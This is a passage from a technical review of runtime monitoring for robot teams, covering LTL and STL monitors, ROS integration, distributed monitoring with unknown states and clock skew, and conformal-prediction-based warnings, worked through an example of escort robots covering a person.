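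Rewriting gives the correct three-valued verdicts only if the simplification is thorough enough. Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the verdicts are correct as long as the monitor identifies every formula that is always true and every formula that can never be true. A weaker simplifier may delay the verdict. For example, it may not reduce "next covered or next not covered" to true until the monitor has read another row.

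It may also miss a violation altogether. Bauer and colleagues discuss the rule "always (separated or eventually false)", which means the same as "always separated" because "false" never becomes true. After a violation, "eventually false" remains, and rewriting it gives "eventually false" again. A simplifier that handles only "and", "or" and "not" would therefore report "undecided" forever. Engineers are unlikely to write such a rule by hand, but a program that generates rules might. Translating the remaining formula into automata at every step makes complete simplification possible, but it is slow.

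The formula can also grow exponentially as the monitor rewrites it, although Amjad and colleagues cite reports that simplifying it at every step keeps it manageable in most practical cases. An automaton is the better choice for a fixed rule on a small on-board computer, because most of the computation happens before the run. Rewriting is more convenient when people need to see what the rule still requires, or when each agent has its own obligations.

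### Rules that no monitor can decide

Suppose P can call for help, and the rule is "whenever P calls, an escort eventually answers". After any finite trace, P may call again and never get an answer, which would violate the rule, or an escort may answer in every row from then on, which would satisfy it. No monitor can therefore decide this rule. A deadline for the answer would again make violations detectable.

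Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no further observation can lead to a definite verdict. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly traces. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are rules that a finite trace can always confirm if they hold, such as "P eventually reaches the exit".

A rule can also become undecidable partway through a run, as with "P leaves within a minute, or E1 keeps returning to its dock forever". If P leaves in time, the verdict is "satisfied". If P misses the deadline, no later event can decide the rule, so there is no reason to keep monitoring it. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions of monitorability. Under the weakest, this rule is monitorable because at least one finite trace decides it. A stricter definition is more useful for robots in service, since a monitor that can become useless after a minute offers little protection.

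Unmonitorable rules are common, so it is worth running a generator on a rule before relying on it. For 43 of the 97 usable LTL rules that Bauer and colleagues took from the survey, the generator produced a monitor with a single state, "undecided".

### How long an STL verdict takes

The horizon of an STL formula is the length of trace that its time limits require. A predicate has horizon 0. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their parts, and "always" or "eventually" over [a, b] adds b to the horizon of the formula inside. The rule

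always[0, 60] (d(H, P) ≤ 6 implies eventually[0, 1] covered)

has a horizon of 61 seconds. A monitor that waits for the whole horizon would report a failure at 2 s almost a minute late.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor that calculates a lower and an upper bound on the final margin instead of waiting for it. For a moment already observed, both bounds of a predicate equal its measured value. For a future moment, they are the smallest and largest values the predicate can take. The monitor then applies the usual minima and maxima separately to the lower and upper bounds. The rule is violated once the upper bound is negative and satisfied once the lower bound is positive.

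The table shows these bounds in metres for the example. A distance cannot be negative, so the separation margin cannot fall below −1 and the cover margin cannot fall below −6. The last column applies only to the obligation that begins at 2 s.

| After the row for | Separation, 0 to 4 s | Strict cover, 0 to 4 s | Cover within 1 s of 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1 to 1.00 | −6 to 3.22 | −6 to ∞ |
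| 1 s | −1 to 1.00 | −6 to 1.62 | −6 to ∞ |
| 2 s | −1 to 1.00 | −6 to −0.34 | −0.34 to 0.75 |
| 3 s | −1 to 0.12 | −6 to −0.34 | 0.25 |
| 4 s | 0.12 | −0.34 | 0.25 |

The strict rule is violated at 2 s, two seconds before its horizon ends. The separation rule is satisfied only at 4 s, because until then the robots could still collide. Without an end time, the separation rule's lower bound would stay at −1 as long as the team kept running.

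The calculation by Deshmukh and colleagues does not give the tightest possible bounds when the same quantity appears twice in a formula, although they state that it does. For example, the margin of "x ≥ 0 or not x ≥ 0" is the absolute value of x, which is never negative. But if x can range from −1 to 1, the calculation gives −1 as the lower bound for a future moment. The bounds are still safe to use, but a verdict may come later than necessary.

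### Time and memory

To evaluate an "always" over the next 60 seconds, the monitor computes the minimum over a window that slides forward with each sample. Deshmukh and colleagues use a method by Lemire that avoids rescanning the whole window by storing only the values that could still become the minimum. When a new value arrives, the monitor deletes all stored values that are at least as large, since the new one will stay in the window longer. In the example, the first three separation margins are all 1.00, so each replaces the one before it, and the 0.12 at 3 s replaces the last of them. The 0.50 at 4 s then joins the list because it could become the minimum once 0.12 leaves the window. Each value enters and leaves the list once, so the average computation per sample does not depend on the window's length.

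If "always" has no end time, the monitor needs to store only one number for the separation rule, the smallest margin so far. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is also enough for several other common rules without time limits. In most of their experiments, stopping each simulation as soon as the verdict was certain saved 10–20% of the simulation time, while monitoring added less than 1%.

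Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) present *MSTLO*, a library for Rust and Python that can wait for the full horizon, report true or false as early as possible, or calculate bounds. They compared it with RTAMT, an older Python library that always waits. The table gives the average time per sample in microseconds on a recent laptop processor for MSTLO's Rust version and RTAMT's faster mode.

| Rule | MSTLO, full wait | MSTLO, early true or false | MSTLO, bounds | RTAMT |
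|---|---|---|---|---|
| two limits on x, no temporal operator | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.10 |
| "always" over 1,000 samples with "eventually" over 100 inside | 0.29 | 0.27 | 469 | 4.76 |
| "until" over 1,000 samples | 4.39 | 1.12 | 2,730 | 218 |

Bounds take longer to compute because Lemire's method removes far fewer stored values when they are overlapping intervals. At 20 samples a second, the monitor has 50 milliseconds per sample, so even 2.7 milliseconds is acceptable for a single rule. But if a team of sixteen had a rule like the second one for each of its 120 pairs, calculating the bounds would take 56 milliseconds per sample, while early true-or-false verdicts would take about 0.03 milliseconds. If the monitor only has to raise an alarm, the early verdicts are the better choice because they report a violation without the extra computation.

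MSTLO does not support operators without a time limit. Thomsen and colleagues suggest using a large limit instead, but for checking only that robots stay far enough apart, it is simpler to keep a running minimum of the distance between them.

### Rules about the past

A monitor can check a rule that refers only to the past and present without waiting for later rows. Past-time LTL has operators for such rules, including "previously", which refers to the preceding row, and "since". "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ was true in the current row or an earlier one and φ has been true in every row after that. The new result is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the previous result was true, so the monitor only has to store the previous result for this operator.

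Memory can also stay small when the rules involve measurements. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves, for one such logic, that a monitor can delete older data without affecting any later result if a past-time rule looks back at most h seconds.

The cover rule with one second's delay can be written in past time as "if H was within 6 m in the previous row, P had cover then or has it now". This version is true in all five rows of the example. It gives a definite answer at once, but it does not detect failures earlier. If cover had not returned, both versions would have reported a violation at 3 s. At 2 s the past-time version holds and does not show that the escorts have one second left to restore cover.

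*Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) combines the two kinds of rule. In each combined rule, if the past part holds now, the future part must hold from now on. For the escorts, the past part could be "H is near and P has no cover", and the future part "P has cover in the next row". The monitor checks the past part against the observed trace and the future part against each trajectory that the robots' controller predicts. The controller can then choose among the trajectories that pass. Reading a predicted trajectory backwards, from its last state to the present, turns the future part into a past-time rule, so one program can check both parts.

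That program, Reelay, takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. Ulus expects modern controllers to produce thousands of predictions with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 1,000 predictions of 300 states would take 30 milliseconds, which is fast enough for ten decisions a second but not for fifty. Ulus describes the design but does not test the whole system. When a trajectory passes the check, this shows only that the prediction follows the rule.

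### Attaching a monitor to robot software

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. Nodes publish streams of data, such as positions, on named topics. They can also call services, which return an answer, and start actions, which are longer tasks such as driving to a place.

ROSMonitoring adds monitors without changing the robots' code. An engineer lists the messages to check in a configuration file, and a generator creates monitor nodes and redirects those messages through them. The monitor nodes pass each message to a separate program, the oracle, which evaluates the rule. Engineers can therefore change the logic without changing the connection to the robot. A monitor can log messages for later, warn about violations while the robot runs, or filter out messages that break the rule.

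Filtering on provisional verdicts can block requests too early. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extends ROSMonitoring to services, and its monitor blocks a service request even if the violation is only provisional. Under the delayed cover rule, such a monitor could block requests at 2 s, when the escorts still have time to restore cover.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) adds support for actions in ROS 2, the current version of ROS. ROS 2 implements each action with two topics and three services, so the monitor has to work out which messages belong to the same task. The monitor can reject a task before the robot accepts it. After that, it has to request cancellation, because hiding the progress messages would not stop the robot. In a simulation of a mobile robot with an arm, the monitor allowed driving only while the arm was in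 a safe position, and it rejected new arm movements while the robot was driving.

An online filter holds each message until the oracle replies, so it slows communication. Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that the delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of action calls, and also increased with larger results and more pairs of communicating nodes. All of a monitor's messages share one connection to the oracle, so a check on one escort's task can delay a check on another's. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that the recording tool ros2_tracing adds less than 15% to the average message delay, but it only records events, so another program has to check the rules. For the separation rule, logging with warnings seems preferable to filtering, because delaying position messages could cause a collision.

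### Messages that arrive late or out of order

A central monitor for the example team receives positions from several robots, and some messages may arrive late. Suppose E2's position for 4 s arrives before E1's. A monitor that always uses the latest positions would compare E1 at 3 s, (4.5, 1), with E2 at 4 s, (4.9, 1.2). It would calculate a distance of 0.45 m and report a violation, although the recorded distances were 1.12 m at 3 s and 1.63 m at 4 s. A definite verdict is permanent, so the monitor could not retract the violation when E1's position for 4 s arrived.

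Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues solve this with a queue for each topic. The monitor releases a message only when every queue contains at least one, and it always releases the message published earliest. They prove that the oracle then receives all messages in the right order, as long as messages on each topic arrive in order. In 2024 this feature was available only for ROS 1.

The method has two weaknesses for a robot team. If E2's radio fails, E2's list stays empty and the monitor releases nothing, so it would not report a collision between P and E1. Filtering can also bring the system to a standstill if the monitor holds back a message until a reply to that same message arrives, because the reply cannot be sent until the message is delivered.

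Sorting by time of publication also requires the robots' clocks to agree. For a robot moving at 2 m/s, a clock error of 10 milliseconds is equivalent to a position error of 2 cm, which uses up part of the separation margin.

The order of some events does not matter, such as when two escorts each report that they are in position. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a temporal logic that gives the same verdict for every order of independent events. However, its monitors can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, so sorting events by time is usually more practical.

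*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) describes a monitor that treats messages that have not arrived as unknown and reports a verdict as soon as the available data settle it. It could report a collision between P and E1 without hearing from E2. The prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule. For comparison, sixteen robots that each send 20 positions a second produce 320 events per second.

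## Monitoring when no robot sees the whole team

A central monitor needs a working link to every robot. In a crowded building, E1 may lose sight of E2 behind a wall, or E2's radio messages may not get through. If E1 has to check the team's rules itself, it must do so without some of the other robots' states. Its clock may also differ from theirs, so two positions stamped "3 s" can come from slightly different moments. When E2 is silent, E1 cannot tell whether E2 has nothing to report or is out of contact. Most published methods solve one of these problems and assume the others do not arise.

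### Counting with unknown states

STL-GO, the logic that counts neighbours in several graphs, has a distributed monitor that can handle missing states. Zhao, Yu and colleagues give each agent its own monitor, which works on a recorded trace. The monitor has the agent's own states and whatever the agent has obtained about the others by sensing, by radio or through a third agent. It marks every other state as unknown.

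A predicate about an unknown state has the value "unknown". The monitor then combines values with three-valued truth tables:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| not unknown | unknown |
| false and unknown | false |
| true and unknown | unknown |
| true or unknown | true |
| false or unknown | unknown |

"Always" follows the same table as "and", and "eventually" the same as "or".

For the graph operators, suppose that the number of neighbours with some property must lie between e₁ and e₂. The monitor counts the neighbours known to have the property, S, and those not known to lack it, N. N includes all the unknown cases, so the true number lies between S and N. The verdict is

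- satisfied if S ≥ e₁ and N ≤ e₂,
- violated if N < e₁ or S > e₂,
- unknown otherwise.

An agent always reaches a definite verdict if it has the states of all the neighbours the formula refers to, including neighbours of neighbours when operators are nested. It can sometimes reach one without any of these states. For example, if a rule requires two suitable neighbours and the agent has only one, the rule is violated whatever that neighbour is doing.

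Zhao, Yu and colleagues state that the monitor is sound, meaning that its "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are always correct. This claim needs correcting because STL-GO's operators count edges, while the distributed rule as published counts neighbours. If a requirement is for five edges and an agent has five edges to three suitable neighbours, the requirement is met, but the monitor would count three and report a violation. The distributed rule is sound if no two agents share more than one edge, or if the monitor counts each neighbour once per edge.

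Soundness also depends on the assumption that every agent knows all the graphs, including their weights. Zhao, Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable when the network is fixed or changes slowly. It is harder to defend for escorts, whose distances to each other change constantly. An agent that knows every weight in the distance graph knows how far apart all the robots are, which is much of the information it was assumed to lack.

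A sound monitor may still be of little use if it often returns "unknown". In the bike-sharing study, the distributed monitor ran at one busy station, which received data only from stations within set limits of distance and travel time. One rule said that whenever more than 15 bikes arrived there in an hour, at most four nearby stations could gain more than five bikes. The full data showed that the rule held on 12 of 31 days and failed on 19. The distributed monitor confirmed the 12 days but returned "unknown" for the other 19, so it detected no violations. To detect one, it would have needed data from at least five stations that had each gained more than five bikes. The distributed monitor took 0.63 milliseconds per day of data on average, compared with 0.34 for the central monitor.

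### The drone study

The drone study has the same gap between what an agent could check and what the experiment tested. Zhao, Yu and colleagues simulated teams of 4 to 500 drones that fly from their stations to inspect places in a city and then return. The drones are split evenly into two categories. Drones in the same category can always communicate and can sense each other within a mile, but drones in different categories can do neither.

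Besides the separation rules, the study checked two rules about contact, again at 81 starting times with a two-minute window. The "contact" rule, described earlier, here requires one chosen drone to have a neighbour in each of the sensing and communication graphs at some moment in the window. The "nearby" rule requires every drone within a mile of drone 1 to be able to sense or communicate with it throughout the window.

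| Drones | "Contact" held | Time (ms) | "Nearby" held | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 of 81 | 0.0022 | 64 of 81 | 0.0085 |
| 10 | 22 of 81 | 0.0044 | 61 of 81 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 38 of 81 | 0.017 | 33 of 81 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 61 of 81 | 0.035 | 17 of 81 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 38 of 81 | 0.17 | 14 of 81 | 1.19 |

The "nearby" rule fails more often in larger teams, probably because a drone of the other category is more likely to be within a mile.

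All these results come from the central monitor. Separation and contact depend only on the graphs, which every drone is assumed to know, so a distributed monitor would return the same verdicts. The study therefore did not run the distributed monitor, and its results do not show how often a drone with partial data could reach a verdict.

### The example from E1's position

Suppose that at 3 s, E1 has its own position, (4.5, 1), and sees P at (3, 0) and H at (6, 4), but has no data about E2. H is 5 m from P, so the cover rule applies.

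E1 is 0.60 m from the segment between H and P, so it provides cover with a margin of 0.15 m. The rule requires at least one covering escort. One is known to cover and two are not known to fail, so the verdict is "satisfied". E2 is closer to the segment, which gives the team a margin of 0.25 m. E1 can reach the verdict without this information because another escort can only raise the margin.

The separation rule requires all three pairwise distances to be at least 1 m. E1 is 1.80 m from P, but E2's distances to P and E1 are unknown to it. With one condition true and two unknown, the rule's truth value is unknown, so E1 cannot confirm separation. E1 can calculate only an upper bound of 0.80 m on the margin, which is actually 0.12 m. If E1 had the full distance graph, as STL-GO assumes, it could confirm separation without E2's position.

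A monitor can confirm a "some robot" rule with data about one robot, but it needs data about every robot to conclude that the rule has failed. It can detect a violation of an "every pair" rule from a single pair, but needs data about every pair to confirm that the rule holds.

This matters most for alarms. At 2 s, neither escort covers P. E1 can calculate that it is 1.41 m from the segment, but without E2's position it has to return "unknown", and so does E2 without E1's position, so neither can raise an alarm alone. Separation alarms are easier because each robot can measure its distance to nearby robots and report any distance that is too short. No robot needs to see the whole team, as long as at least one robot in each pair can see the other.

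A safer design for cover has each covering escort announce that it is in position, and treats P as exposed if no announcement arrives in time. Lost messages then cause false alarms instead of missed exposures.

### Passing unfinished formulas between robots

Robots can send each other only the questions they cannot answer, instead of sharing all their data. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) applies this approach to LTL rules. Each robot's monitor starts with the whole formula and can observe only its own propositions. Each monitor may send one message per time step over a shared synchronous bus, and the message arrives in the next step.

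The method extends the rewriting that central monitors use. In each step, a monitor does the following:

1. It adds any formulas it has received to its own, joined with "and".
2. It replaces the propositions it can observe with true or false. A proposition that belongs to another robot becomes a question about the past, such as "did E2 cover P one step ago?"
3. It simplifies the formula and reports a verdict if the result is true or false.
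4. If questions remain, it sends the whole formula to a robot that can answer the oldest one, and keeps only an empty placeholder. A fixed order of the robots settles ties.

To answer questions about the past, each monitor stores its own recent observations.

Take the strict cover rule C, "always (near implies (E1 covers or E2 covers))". P's monitor observes whether H is near, and each escort's monitor observes whether that escort covers P. With one step per row and ties settled in the order P, E1, E2, the monitors hold the following after each row:

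| Time (s) | P's monitor | E1's monitor | E2's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C, and "at 0 s, was H far away or did E1 cover?" (sends to P) |
| 1 | C | C, and "at 1 s, was H far away or did E2 cover?" (sends to P) | empty |
| 2 | C, and "at 2 s, did E1 or E2 cover?" (sends to E1) | empty | empty |
| 3 | empty | C, and "at 2 s, did E2 cover?" (sends to E2) | empty |
| 4 | empty | empty | false |

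E2's monitor reports the violation at 4 s, two steps after it happened. The robots sent four messages. If each had sent its observations to a central monitor for the first three rows, they would have sent nine.

Bauer and Falcone prove that every definite verdict is correct and that, with n robots, it comes at most n steps after a central monitor would have reached it. Each robot needs to store only its last n observations. In the example, the limit is three steps, which is a long delay at one step per second but only 0.15 seconds at 20 steps per second.

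They tested the method on three simulated components. It needed 24–28% as many messages as a central monitor with random formulas, and 4–22% as many with formulas based on common specification patterns. The average delay was less than one step in every test. The message counts don't account for length, though, and a formula can take far more space than the few true-or-false values a robot would send to a central monitor. The central monitor also received every observation, even when nothing had changed. The real saving in radio traffic could therefore be much smaller.

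### Clocks that agree only within a bound

On a synchronous bus, all robots agree on the current step. Ordinary robots have separate clocks, which software can keep within some bound ε of each other. This is called partial synchrony. The order of two events is certain only if their timestamps are at least ε apart; otherwise, either may have come first.

*Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (Momtaz, Abbas and Bonakdarpour, 2023) handles this uncertainty with an SMT solver. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) compares a version of that monitor with a faster method. In both cases, a single monitor receives every agent's signal with its local timestamps, an STL formula and the value of ε. The agents' clocks may run slightly fast or slow within the bound, and each permitted behaviour of the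 clocks gives one possible trace of the whole team. The solver searches for a trace that keeps the rule and for one that breaks it. The verdict is "satisfied" if all the possible traces keep the rule, "violated" if they all break it, and "unknown" otherwise.

In this comparison, each signal keeps its last value until the next sample arrives. Both escorts' positions change at 4 s by their own clocks, but however small ε is, E2's change may come just before E1's. The escorts then briefly appear to be 0.45 m apart, as they did when E1's message was late. One possible trace therefore breaks the separation rule, and the verdict is "unknown". The real escorts moved continuously between samples. At 20 samples a second, an escort driving at 2 m/s moves at most 10 cm between samples, so the effect is much smaller.

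The exact method is slow. For one second of flight by two to four drones, sampled 20 times a second, the solver took between 2.65 and 322 seconds. With four drones and a clock bound of 0.2 seconds or more, it did not finish within six minutes. It was checking only that no two drones were ever at the same point.

The approximate method works out the period in which each change may have occurred, divides time into segments at the ends of these periods, and lists the values each signal might take in each segment. It then evaluates the formula on these lists, without constructing the possible traces. The lists can include combinations that no behaviour of the clocks would produce, so the method returns "unknown" more often, but its definite verdicts are correct. In the drone test, its fastest version took at most 15.8 milliseconds.

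The loss of precision depends on the rule. Bonakdarpour and colleagues used random traces to test the rule "whenever p holds, q must follow within one second", which has the same form as the cover rule with a one-second delay. The approximate method returned "unknown" in 7% of the cases where the exact method found that the rule held, and in 69% of the cases where the exact method found a violation. The approximate method might therefore fail to report most of the escorts' late returns to cover.

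Running the exact method only when the approximate one returns "unknown" gives the same verdicts as the exact method alone, but saved only 21% of the total time. The traces the approximate method could not decide were mostly the ones on which the solver was slow.

For rules about the past, the approximate method can also run online. Each verdict applies to the time ε earlier, because later data can still change the order of anything more recent. On random signals, the method processed each new portion of data in less than 2 milliseconds on average.

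Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, ask *when* a rule could have been broken. The engineer writes a formula for the bad behaviour. The monitor uses the complete recording to calculate every combination of local times that could have been simultaneous and at which the formula could hold. It represents these combinations as regions in a space with one dimension per agent and one for true time. This helps someone looking for the cause of a fault.

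The exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the program encloses each region in simple boxes. The result includes every moment when something could have gone wrong, but may also include moments when nothing could have. With clocks within 0.05 seconds of true time, the program processed six seconds of data in less than six seconds for up to 57 agents if the formula had no temporal operators. For two formulas with temporal operators, the limits were 9 and 6 agents. Running time also varied greatly with the data. With 63 agents and the simplest formula, one run took 0.2 seconds and another took 95 seconds.

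Koll and Abbas allow only predicates that compare one agent's own signal with a constant. This permits "H is near, E1 does not cover and E2 does not cover" if each robot calculates its own part, but rules out predicates on the distance between two escorts, which depends on both their positions.

A monitor can check simple separation without these slower methods by converting the clock error into a position error and subtracting it from the margin. The slower methods are worth using when the rule depends on the order of events, for example when one escort may leave its place only after another has taken over.

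### Measurements as intervals

Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* that almost all earlier STL monitoring algorithms assume that a sensor reading equals the true state. One way to drop this assumption is to replace each reading with an interval that is certain to contain the true value. The monitor then calculates bounds on the margin, as online monitors do for values that have not arrived yet, and returns "unknown" if the bounds do not settle the verdict. Definite verdicts are correct as long as every true value lies within its interval.

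Suppose every position that E1 uses at 3 s may be off by up to e metres. An error in E1's own position changes its distance from the segment by at most e, and errors in the positions of P and H together change it by at most another e. E1's cover margin of 0.15 m is therefore enough for errors of up to 7.5 cm in each position.

A robot can also compute intervals from old data. Suppose E1 last heard from E2 at 2 s, when E2 was at (2, 2), and E2 has a top speed of 2 m/s. At 3 s, E2 must be within 2 m of that point. Its distance from E1 is then between 0.69 and 4.69 m, and its distance from P is between 0.24 and 4.24 m. The team's separation margin lies between −0.76 and 0.80 m, so the verdict is still "unknown". If that report had been at most 0.6 s old, the lower bound would have been positive and E1 could have confirmed separation. An engineer can use the same calculation to work out how often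 the robots must report and how many reports in a row can be lost.

This method needs no extra messages, except to send the error bound if it varies. It doubles the arithmetic for most operators and adds more than that for long sliding windows. Its main weakness is that intervals ignore how errors are related. Suppose a rule requires P to walk at least 3.9 m, and P's position is always off by the same 10 cm. The error cancels out, so the measured distance of 4 m is exact. But the monitor allows for a 10 cm error at each end, gets a range of 3.8 to 4.2 m and returns "unknown".

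Spatial rules are even harder to monitor because an uncertain position can make a radio link uncertain, so the monitor has to consider the graph with and without that link.

### Lost messages and false reports

Of these guarantees, the soundness of STL-GO's distributed monitor is least affected by message loss. A lost state report leaves a state unknown, which can change a definite verdict to "unknown" but never to a wrong one. However, if E1 misses a change in the graph, it may count the wrong neighbours and reach a wrong verdict.

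Intervals also work when reports are lost, if they widen at the robot's top speed until the next report arrives. The clock-skew monitors lack this protection. Bonakdarpour and colleagues assume reliable agents, and Koll and Abbas assume agents that do not fail. If a position update is lost, a monitor that holds the last value treats the robot as if it had not moved, and may return a definite verdict that is wrong.

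Passing formulas between robots is especially vulnerable to lost messages. In the example, P's monitor sends its formula to E1 after the row for 2 s, when the other two monitors are already empty. If that message is lost, no robot holds the rule any more. The team will never report another violation, and an outside observer can't distinguish this from a run in which nothing has gone wrong. Any verdict reached after a loss is still correct, but a verdict is no longer guaranteed within n steps.

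A late message can be worse, because the receiver counts steps back from the moment a question arrives. If P's question "did E1 or E2 cover one step ago?" reaches E1 at 4 s instead of 3 s, E1 will check 3 s instead of 2 s. E1 did cover P at 3 s, so the violation at 2 s will be missed. Adding a timestamp to each question would prevent this. To guard against loss, a robot could keep its formula until the receiver confirms its arrival, but this would require more messages.

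None of these guarantees holds if a robot reports a false position. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021), whose monitors also correct the system's behaviour, explicitly assumes that messages arrive reliably, in order and unaltered, and that no robot sends wrong information. It mentions separate research on how monitors can agree on a verdict when some of them are faulty, but agreement does not help if all the monitors rely on the same false position.

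A false report does the most damage when one robot is enough to satisfy a rule. If E2 wrongly reports that it is on the line between H and P, every monitor that accepts the report will confirm cover. When robots pass formulas to each other, one false answer can also remove a question permanently, because no other robot keeps a copy.

Checking reports against a robot's speed limit exposes some false ones, since a robot cannot jump 5 m between samples, but a false position that changes slowly enough will pass the check. Independent measurements are a better defence. E1 can compare E2's reported position with the distance its own sensors measure, and to check separation it can use the measurement alone. For cover, P could require two escorts to report that they are in position. If at most one of them can be wrong, at least one is there. In STL-GO this only requires raising the minimum count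 from one to two, but both escorts in the example would then have to stay near the line, which would bring them within 1.12 m of each other at 3 s.

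## Warning before a violation happens

In the example run, the strict cover rule fails at 2 s, when H has come within 6 m of P. A warning at 1 s would have given the escorts one second to move. To issue that warning, the monitor has to estimate where everyone will be at 2 s.

A predictive monitor forecasts the team's motion and calculates the rule's margin on the forecast as it would on a recorded trace. It then subtracts a correction for forecast error and warns if the result is zero or negative.

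The simplest forecast assumes that every agent keeps its latest velocity. At 1 s, it puts H at (7, 4) and P at (2, 0) at 2 s, 6.40 m apart. The forecast margin is 0.40 m, so the monitor would not warn without a correction. But H sped up and the true margin was −0.34 m, so the forecast was 0.75 m too high. Subtracting a correction of 0.8 m would have given −0.40 m, and the monitor would have warned in time.

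If the correction is too small, the monitor misses violations, and if it is too large, the monitor warns constantly. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, 2022) note that earlier predictive monitors offered guarantees only when the system was exactly known or the predictor met strong assumptions. Their method calculates the correction from recorded runs and works with any predictor, including a neural network.

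### Choosing the correction from recorded runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. The engineer collects calibration runs, which must not be used to train the predictor. For each run, a program makes the forecast the monitor would make and records the error, defined as the forecast margin minus the true margin. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

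Suppose there are K calibration runs, and the monitor now watches a new run under the same conditions. If we sort the new run's error together with the K earlier ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 positions, because nothing distinguishes the new run from the others. Leaving ties aside, the new error is no larger than the p-th smallest calibration error exactly when it lands in one of the first p positions. The probability of this is p/(K + 1). If the allowed failure rate is δ, the probability must be at least 1 − δ, so the rank is

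p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 500 runs and an allowed failure rate of 20%, the rank is 501 × 0.8 = 400.8, which rounds up to 401, so the correction is the 401st smallest error. The 400th would give a probability of 79.8%, just below the required 80%.

The guarantee does not depend on how the robots move or how good the predictor is, although a poor predictor leads to a large correction. It requires only that the runs be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement.

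The rank must not exceed K, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. This requires 4 runs for a failure rate of 20%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues tried the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft, using 5,680 calibration runs and a failure rate of 5%. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, predicted the aircraft's altitude for the next two seconds. In 96 of 100 test runs, the prediction error was no larger than the correction.

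The predictor forecasts motion rather than verdicts, so it needs no retraining when the rule changes. For a simulated car, the same predictor was used for a limit on how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane and for a recovery rule. The recovery rule requires the car to begin 5 seconds of driving close to the centre within 5 seconds of a large deviation. This rule has the same form as the cover rule that limits later gaps.

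### When the deployed team differs from the simulated one

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and real robots behave differently. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on planning among other moving agents, lists traffic density, visibility, social norms and how agents influence each other as possible causes of distribution shift. If forecast errors are larger in deployment than in simulation, the 401st error is too small a correction.

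*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a larger correction that allows for a limited shift, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended it from single systems to teams and from STL to STREL, the logic with reach and escape operators. One of the measures they use for the shift is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability q in simulation has a probability of at least q − ε in service. To reach 1 − δ in service, the correction must therefore cover 1 − δ + ε in simulation, and the rank becomes

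p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

For ε = 0.14, this is 501 × 0.94 = 470.94, so the monitor has to use the 471st smallest error instead of the 401st.

For ε = 0.2, the rank would be 501, but there are only 500 errors. More runs would not help, since the rank would always be K + 1. A shift of 0.2 allows one run in five to be of a kind that hardly ever occurred in simulation, such as a flight in a gale, with errors larger than any on record. To reach 80% overall, all the other runs would have to stay within the correction, and a finite sample is not enough to determine how large their errors may get. The method therefore gives no finite correction once the shift is as large as the allowed failure rate.

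Just below that limit, the method works but needs more data. With δ = 0.2, it needs at least 16 runs for a shift of 0.14, 99 for 0.19 and 999 for 0.199.

### Finding the part of the rule at risk

The method described so far, called the direct method, gives one lower bound for the whole rule but does not show which robots are the problem. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues offer two variants that do.

The position variant (Variant I) measures how far each agent was from its forecast position at each future time. It divides each error by the typical error for that agent and time, and keeps the largest result from each calibration run. The value at the usual rank then determines a radius around every forecast position. During the run, the monitor finds the worst value each predicate could take with the agents anywhere within these radii.

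The predicate variant (Variant II) does the same with the margins of the individual predicates, so it needs no search over positions. Both variants then combine the lower bounds with the usual minima and maxima. The formula must first be rewritten without "not", because negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

Keeping only the largest error from each run lets a single rank cover all future times. The earlier method by Lindemann, Qin and colleagues divided the allowed failure rate by the number of forecast steps. For the F-16, this left a failure rate of 0.025% for each of 200 steps, so low that even with 5,680 runs, the correction at each step was the largest error recorded.

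Suppose the monitor in the example checks the separation rule at 2 s and again assumes constant velocities. The corrections in this table are invented, and all values are in metres.

| Part of the rule | Forecast margin at 3 s | Correction | Lower bound | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and E1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P and E2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| E1 and E2 | 1.83 | 1.90 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
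| whole rule, direct method | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The predicate variant warns and identifies the two escorts, which actually come close at 3 s. The direct method does not warn, and the team does keep the rule. All four lower bounds are correct, but the direct method's bound is closer to the true value. The forecast for E1 and E2 is off by 1.71 m, yet the forecast margin for the whole rule is off by only 0.88 m because the forecast has a different pair as the closest.

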